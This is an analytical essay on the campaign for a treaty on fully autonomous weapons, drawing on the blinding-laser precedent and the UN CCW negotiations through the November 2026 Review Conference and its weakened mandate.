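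In the spring of 1995 the Chinese company Norinco offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair, advertising that it could injure an enemy's eyes. The US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, which fitted on an M16 rifle and could permanently blind someone a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thought these products helped the campaign, because officials could no longer believe the problem was far off. On 31 August the Pentagon approved a contract for prototypes of the American weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) puts the number at 50, and William Arkin puts it at 20. The day after the approval, the defense secretary, William Perry, announced that the United States would support a ban. On 12 October the Pentagon announced that it was cancelling the programme, and states adopted the protocol the next day.

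The briefing says this happened before the weapons "had started to be deployed", which is slightly too strong. American troops took prototypes of two related lasers to the Gulf War in 1991 but didn't use them.

The protocol is also narrower than the treaty the briefing proposes. It forbids states to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but it permits other military lasers even if they blind someone incidentally. It doesn't forbid production, although ten states wanted it to. Four states objected that a production ban would require verification, and the chairman agreed that inspections would have to be intrusive. Inspections to find a forbidden targeting program would have to be even more intrusive.

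In *Precedent for Preemption*, written for CCW delegates in November 2015, Human Rights Watch and the clinic compared blinding lasers with autonomous weapons in detail. They argued that both offended public conscience, threatened civilians and were likely to spread, and that states could ban either without giving up the wider technology. They admitted that blinding lasers were one specific weapon that would not have transformed warfare, whereas autonomous weapons were a broad class that might. They believed this difference made a ban more urgent.

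Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, answered within weeks in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015). She combined two historical studies of weapons bans into a list of twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. A ban has better prospects, for example, if the weapon is ineffective, armies can achieve the same thing by other means, no army has yet adopted it, the ban has a clear scope and others can detect violations. Crootof found that only one of the twelve conditions, an active civil society campaign, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. Blinding lasers met many of the conditions, since armies could dazzle an enemy temporarily instead and governments knew exactly what they were giving up.

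The American decision supports Crootof's explanation. William Arkin reports that Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said that blinding made many people uncomfortable and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. Public pressure also mattered. *Optical warfare*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, quotes an Army programme manager who blamed the cancellation on the stigma of laser weapons. But the stigma was attached to a weapon that the Pentagon had decided it could do without. Few defence ministries would say they could do without a drone that keeps attacking when the enemy jams its radio.

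The publishers reply that a more dangerous weapon needs a ban more urgently. That reply is about whether a ban is desirable, while Crootof was asking whether states would accept one, so both may be right. Crootof did recommend some new law, in the form of a framework convention with protocols on particular problems such as accountability and the spread of the weapons.

The laser case also fits poorly with the briefing's argument for acting early. Governments ignored the warnings while the weapon was hypothetical and agreed to a ban once two countries were about to produce it. The United States then gave up a weapon it had already paid to develop, which the briefing describes as very hard to do.

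### Acting before the weapons exist

The argument for a ban in advance is that governments find weapons hard to give up once they have invested in them. An army that has bought a weapon wants to use it, and no government wants to give one up while its rivals keep theirs. *Advancing the Debate* supports this argument with the precautionary principle, which the 1992 Rio Declaration applies to the environment. The principle holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The paper counts only the expense of negotiating and implementing a treaty as the cost of a ban, and finds it small. Anderson and Waxman thought the main loss would be the lives that better weapons might have saved, and the principle doesn't help weigh that possible loss against the harm a ban might prevent.

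Anderson (2017) later asked why states were in such a hurry over weapons that were "merely hypothetical" when they showed little interest in a treaty on cyber-weapons, which already existed and were spreading. The publishers would answer that a ban is easier while the weapons are hypothetical.

As a first step, the briefing proposes national moratoriums, an idea it takes from Christof Heyns's 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council. Each government would refrain from developing or deploying the weapons while states negotiated, and a government that did not want to join a treaty could keep its moratorium instead. This avoids years of waiting for agreement, but it doesn't solve the problem of rivalry, since a government can lift its moratorium as soon as it suspects that another country has gone ahead.

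The ban would also cover research on technology that can be used only for fully autonomous weapons or is explicitly intended for them. Self-driving cars and remotely controlled drones would be unaffected. This narrow scope answers the objection that a ban would hold back civilian robotics, but it leaves little research to prohibit. Navigation, image recognition and target tracking all have other uses, and a contractor can describe almost any project as an improvement to a drone with a human operator. In practice, the rule would mainly stop governments from openly ordering a fully autonomous weapon, which the publishers wanted to forbid as a matter of principle.

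The briefing presents the X-47B, an experimental US Navy aircraft, as a precursor of fully autonomous weapons because it could take off and land by itself and had weapons bays. The proposed limits on research would still have allowed the project, since self-flying aircraft have many uses.

The X-47B was also a poor predictor. The Navy landed it on an aircraft carrier in July 2013, three months before the briefing came out, and refuelled it in flight in 2015, but never armed it. In 2016 the Navy dropped its plans for a surveillance and strike successor and turned to an unmanned tanker, the MQ-25. The briefing also cited two planning documents. A 2011 document called full autonomy the "ultimate goal" for American ground robots, and in a 2009 document the Air Force expected AI to let machines make combat decisions without necessarily needing human input. These documents show what planners hoped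 for, but not that anyone had funded it.

Autonomous attack came from smaller and cheaper machines. If the Harpy counts, it had arrived before 2013. Anderson and Waxman wrote that year that some defensive systems already met the Pentagon's definition, and in Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, the title states the conclusion. The publishers still maintained in November 2015 that the weapons did not exist. Much of this disagreement is about the definition, but there has also been new evidence from wars since then:

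- In Libya, a UN panel of experts reported in 2021, forces had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones programmed to attack without a link to an operator. The panel did not say whether any of them had killed someone in that mode.
- In Ukraine, drone software commonly takes over for the last part of an attack, after a pilot has marked the target. The Ukrainian company Saker went further in 2023, telling New Scientist that its drones had carried out a small number of attacks with no operator involved.
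- In Gaza, the best-known Israeli system, Lavender, is not a weapon that fires by itself. It marks people as suspected militants, and officers then approve the strikes, sometimes after about twenty seconds according to a 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine. The Israeli military says that analysts check each target independently.

This is enough to show that a ban could no longer come before the technology, though it doesn't prove that armies now routinely let machines choose whom to kill. Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* (2026) quotes an Amnesty International director who said in November that autonomous weapons were "no longer a hypothetical future threat".

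The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command is better evidence for the briefing's point about investment. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced on 30 September 2026 that it would bring the military's drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent reports that a memo of 30 November gave the team planning the command until 4 December to direct the services on career fields in robotics, and until 7 January to propose a commander to the president. The command's approved mission is to build cheap unmanned forces in large numbers, and the memo doesn't mention weapons that choose their own targets. But once thousands of people have careers in autonomous warfare and companies depend on its contracts, a treaty that restricts it will have more opponents.

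### From a total ban to a mixed treaty

Human Rights Watch's demand has changed somewhat since 2013. Human Rights Watch (2016), an expanded version of its replies to critics, still called for a prohibition on fully autonomous weapons, and Human Rights Watch and the clinic repeated the demand for a pre-emptive ban in August 2018. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaigner’s Kit* (April 2019) also describes the goal as a treaty "to ban killer robots".

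The change began in November 2019, when the campaign circulated a proposal that combined prohibitions with positive obligations (things states must do). Bonnie Docherty, who worked for both Human Rights Watch and the clinic, prepared the explanatory paper. Docherty (2020) describes a treaty organized around meaningful human control, which the proposal divides into three kinds of components: what the operator understands and has time to consider; what the technology allows, such as calling off an attack; and where and for how long the weapon operates.

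In May 2021 the ICRC called for a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and would regulate the rest to keep them under human control. By December, Human Rights Watch and the clinic were jointly recommending "prohibitions and regulations" in *Crunch Time on Killer Robots*. Human Rights Watch evidently did not regard the change as a retreat, since it still wrote in a news release that month of a growing desire "for a ban on killer robots" and gave the ICRC's mixed proposal as an example (Human Rights Watch, 2021).

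Human Rights Watch does not seem to have set out its reasons for the change in one place, but its stated aim of preserving meaningful human control over the use of force partly explains it. A single ban requires states to decide whether each weapon is fully autonomous. A treaty about control can cover every weapon that selects its own targets, prohibit those that nobody can control and put conditions on the rest. It also lets navies keep their missile defences, which no major navy would scrap.

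The current proposal is therefore narrower than the old one in some ways and wider in others. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch and the clinic ask states to prohibit autonomous weapons that inherently operate without meaningful human control, and all those that target people. A weapon like the Harpy, which attacks radars, might remain legal if its users limited the area and duration of its search. The Phalanx, which the briefing tentatively exempted, would have to meet conditions for the first time. A sentry gun that fired on people by itself would be illegal under either proposal.

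The coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, asks for the same combination in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, urges states to act now to keep human control. For the weapons that remain legal, the combination means accepting the disputes that the briefing gave as a reason to reject regulation. Somebody will have to decide how large an area a drone may search and for how long, and whether a particular attack stayed within those limits.

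## How the briefing was used, and the United Nations talks that followed

In early 2013 governments had never discussed fully autonomous weapons at the United Nations. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London on 23 April to change that, with Human Rights Watch as its first coordinator. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *UN* (2013), a press release from that October, names the nine organisations on the campaign's steering committee. Five were international: Human Rights Watch, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (a group of academics chaired by Noel Sharkey), the Nobel Women's Initiative, the Pugwash Conferences, and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. The other four were national groups from Britain, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands. Some of the people involved had campaigned against other weapons before, including Jody Williams, who spoke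 for the Nobel Women's Initiative and had shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign against landmines.

### From London to the CCW in seven months

Christof Heyns presented a report to the UN Human Rights Council at the end of May. He asked each government for a moratorium on producing, transferring, acquiring and using the weapons, and proposed a panel of experts to study them. "Machines lack morality and mortality", Heyns wrote, and so should not hold power over human life. More than two dozen states spoke in the debate on 29 May. According to Human Rights Watch, they all agreed that the prospect of such weapons needed urgent international action, but this did not commit any of them to a ban.

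On 16 October Sharkey's committee released a statement by 272 computing experts, engineers and roboticists from 37 countries. They asked for a ban on developing and deploying the weapons because, they said, there was no clear scientific evidence that robots could identify targets accurately, understand a situation or judge proportionality, or would be able to in the foreseeable future.

The briefing came out five days later, on the day of a campaign event at the United Nations in New York, where the General Assembly's disarmament committee was meeting. In a press release the same day, Human Rights Watch (2013) asked governments to support international talks, a more modest request than a ban, though its arms director, Steve Goose, added that a pre-emptive ban was "the only viable solution". Governments could agree to talks without accepting anything in the briefing, and most of those that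 responded did so. Human Rights Watch also noted in the release, but not in the briefing, that senior American officials could waive the Pentagon's directive.

In November, Human Rights Watch and IHRC sent a memorandum, *The Need for New Law to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), to the delegates who would decide whether the CCW took up the subject. They asked the delegates to adopt a mandate to discuss the weapons in 2014 "with an eye to negotiating a new protocol as quickly as possible". Much of the memorandum repeats the briefing in a form suited to diplomats, but it improves on the briefing in places. It defines the weapons by the absence of "meaningful" human intervention and acknowledges that the American directive has loopholes.

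However, the memorandum overstates its support. The text says that at least 30 nations "had expressed concern" about the weapons, but the footnote says only that 30 had spoken publicly about them, and its list includes the United States, Russia, China and Britain.

On 15 November, less than four weeks after the briefing appeared, the CCW's parties, which then numbered 117 according to Human Rights Watch, agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts in May 2014 on what they called "lethal autonomous weapons systems". They did not commit to any negotiations.

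### How much the briefing mattered

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots distributed the briefing, listing it as further reading in its October press release alongside the scientists' statement, Carpenter's survey and the Heyns report. The press contact on that release was Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, so the same organisation wrote the briefing and ran the coalition that circulated it. Article 36, the British member of the campaign's steering committee, posted the release on its website with the same reading list.

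There is no comparable evidence that the briefing changed a government's mind, and the order of events makes a large effect unlikely. Austria, Egypt, France and Pakistan had called for talks earlier in October. France was to chair the CCW's November meeting and had been asking other governments to put the weapons on the meeting's programme. Heyns had reported under a UN mandate, and the scientists had technical authority that Human Rights Watch lacked. These governments, Heyns and the scientists were all pushing for talks in the same few weeks, so the effect of a ten-page briefing cannot be separated from theirs. Most governments had no position yet, and the briefing's most plausible use was to give their officials ready answers.

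Human Rights Watch's decision to take up the cause probably mattered more than any one document. Charli Carpenter argued in *"Lost" Causes* (2014) that a few large, well-connected organisations largely determine which problems reach the international agenda, because others in their network follow their lead. The campaign against autonomous weapons fits this account well. Sharkey, the philosopher Robert Sparrow and two colleagues founded their committee in 2009, but governments paid little attention until Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity* in 2012 and then agreed to coordinate a coalition.

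The same organisations used methods that had worked against other weapons. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, political scientists in Germany, criticised this approach in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), which compares the campaign with those against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. Unlike landmines, which a treaty can name as objects and whose effects on people campaigners could show, autonomy is a function that software can add to many kinds of weapon, and it had no known victims in 2013. Rosert and Sauer also thought it risky to rely on the claim that machines cannot tell civilians from combatants, because better technology could weaken it. They recommended that campaigners put the argument from human dignity first and ask for a requirement of human control.

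This criticism applies closely to the briefing, which puts distinction first and leaves out the dignity of the person attacked. The long failure to agree on a definition also supports the point about functions. But the legal argument had a practical advantage in 2013, because the CCW exists to apply the laws of war to particular weapons and its delegations include military lawyers whose work involves distinction and proportionality. An appeal to dignity alone might not have got the subject onto their agenda. The campaign had in any case moved towards a requirement of human control by 2019.

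### Twelve years of talks

The CCW held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016. In December 2016 its parties created a Group of Governmental Experts, a formal body in which states take part, and it first met in November 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles, including that international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. At the Review Conference of December 2021, many states wanted to begin negotiating a treaty, but the conference could not agree to do so and the group continued its discussions.

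Supporters of a treaty then turned to the UN General Assembly, which can adopt resolutions by majority vote. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on the weapons by 152 votes to 4, with the United States in favour. A month earlier, the CCW had given the expert group until 2026 to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be a treaty.

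The group finished its work in September 2026. Human Rights Watch said in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final report did not fully reflect the progress states had made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Løvold, whose employer campaigns for a treaty, called the report heavily watered down and blamed the United States and Russia.

The next Review Conference was due in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end. Six days later the General Assembly's disarmament committee called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument".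 Løvold reports that 163 states voted for the resolution, 9 abstained and 5 voted against: the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea.

That majority may include governments that do not want a treaty, because an "instrument" can be a set of voluntary guidelines. A better measure of support for a treaty is the campaign's own count during the conference, reported in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

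### How a few states blocked a treaty mandate

The CCW has 128 parties and takes decisions by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal for as long as it keeps objecting. The General Assembly's vote could not override such an objection, because its resolutions are recommendations.

Russia objected from the first morning, refusing to accept the agenda. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen (*UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026) that the dispute was over the European Union's right to speak, and that the conference ended without formally adopting an agenda or rules of procedure. Delegates got around the veto by meeting informally, which kept out observers. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair over the exclusion of countries that are not parties to the convention, according to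 Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting.

NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the United States wanted five years to discuss voluntary guidelines. Russia had also said it preferred discussions and guidelines to negotiations and a protocol. Diplomats who spoke to the Guardian accused Russia of filibustering but said the Americans were looking for a text that everyone could accept.

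*‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’: UN puts off 'killer robot' rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico report in which two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France, which had put the weapons on the CCW's agenda in 2013, asked for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. China said it was open to a new protocol. Because Russia did most of the objecting, the more reluctant of these governments never had to say whether they would have blocked a treaty mandate themselves.

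Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, records how the text changed:

| When | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft finished by 2028 |
| Thursday 19 November, evening | The same, but with every operative part in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate" |
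| Friday, afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts that would presumably become a protocol; then the same without that presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force left open |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

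The alternative wording on Thursday was copied from the 2023 mandate, so accepting it would have meant carrying on as before. In an opening message on Monday, reported in Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026), the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had asked for the prohibitions and restrictions that were dropped on Saturday morning.

Supporters of a treaty made every major concession because they would have had nothing to show for a decade of work if the talks failed, while Russia and the United States could have kept developing their weapons. "We cannot leave the table with empty hands", the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer said on Friday, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

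### What the conference adopted

The decision gives states two years to elaborate an instrument on autonomous weapons under international humanitarian law. A group of governmental experts will report in 2028. The decision does not settle whether the instrument will be binding or what it will contain. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, told AFP that the talks should work out which weapons the law forbids and which it allows but could regulate. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) also quotes Thöni as saying some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate".

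Switzerland's foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament" in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half full or half empty. Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026.

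The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. Before the conference, the coalition had described any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol as "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject". Verity Coyle, deputy arms director at Human Rights Watch, found the outcome "disappointing".

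The wording gives the favourable reading some support, because from 2023 the experts had to produce elements of an instrument and now they have to produce the instrument itself. "Elaborate" can also mean drafting a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, used the word when it set up the committee that later wrote the UN convention against cybercrime. But that committee was told to elaborate a convention, while the experts' mandate no longer includes the word "protocol". That omission matters more than the change of verb, because it lets any state argue until 2028 that the experts should write guidelines. Even if they do draft a treaty, one objection will be enough to stop the CCW from adopting it. Switzerland and the UN disarmament office also had an interest in showing that the forum they had just run could still reach agreements.

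### A treaty outside the CCW

States that want a treaty can also make one outside the CCW, as they did for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. After a CCW Review Conference failed to agree on negotiations in November 2006, Norway invited willing governments to Oslo. In February 2007, 46 states declared there that they would conclude a ban by the end of 2008. They worked on the text at meetings in Lima, Vienna and Wellington, and adopted it in Dublin in May 2008. The Dublin rules allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed, so no single government could block the text.

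This Oslo Process took 15 months from the declaration to the adopted treaty. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who took part in it, gave the same figure in November when she dismissed the five years the United States had requested. The CCW has been much slower. It last adopted new limits on a weapon in 1996, and its most recent protocol, from 2003, covers clearing explosives left behind after a war.

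An outside process can also win over reluctant governments. Britain arrived in Dublin wanting to keep some of its cluster munitions but agreed during the conference to give them all up. France, Germany and Japan also joined the treaty. All four were reportedly among the countries that resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons in 2026, so their opposition may not be final. However, the cluster munitions they gave up were old weapons with a record of killing civilians years after a war, whereas their armed forces are still acquiring autonomous capabilities.

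The United States, Russia, China and Israel stayed out of the cluster munitions treaty. The United States, Russia and Israel would almost certainly stay out of an autonomous weapons treaty negotiated outside the CCW, and China might too, despite its willingness to see a protocol within the CCW. The consensus rule keeps these countries in the CCW because it guarantees that nobody can outvote them. A treaty made elsewhere would set stricter rules for its members but lose these countries' participation.

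Løvold writes that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons must now act outside the CCW, but Rauf expects them to wait. If they do wait, a new Oslo Process will depend on whether the CCW produces anything useful in 2027 and 2028, and on whether the states that want a treaty are then willing to negotiate outside it.
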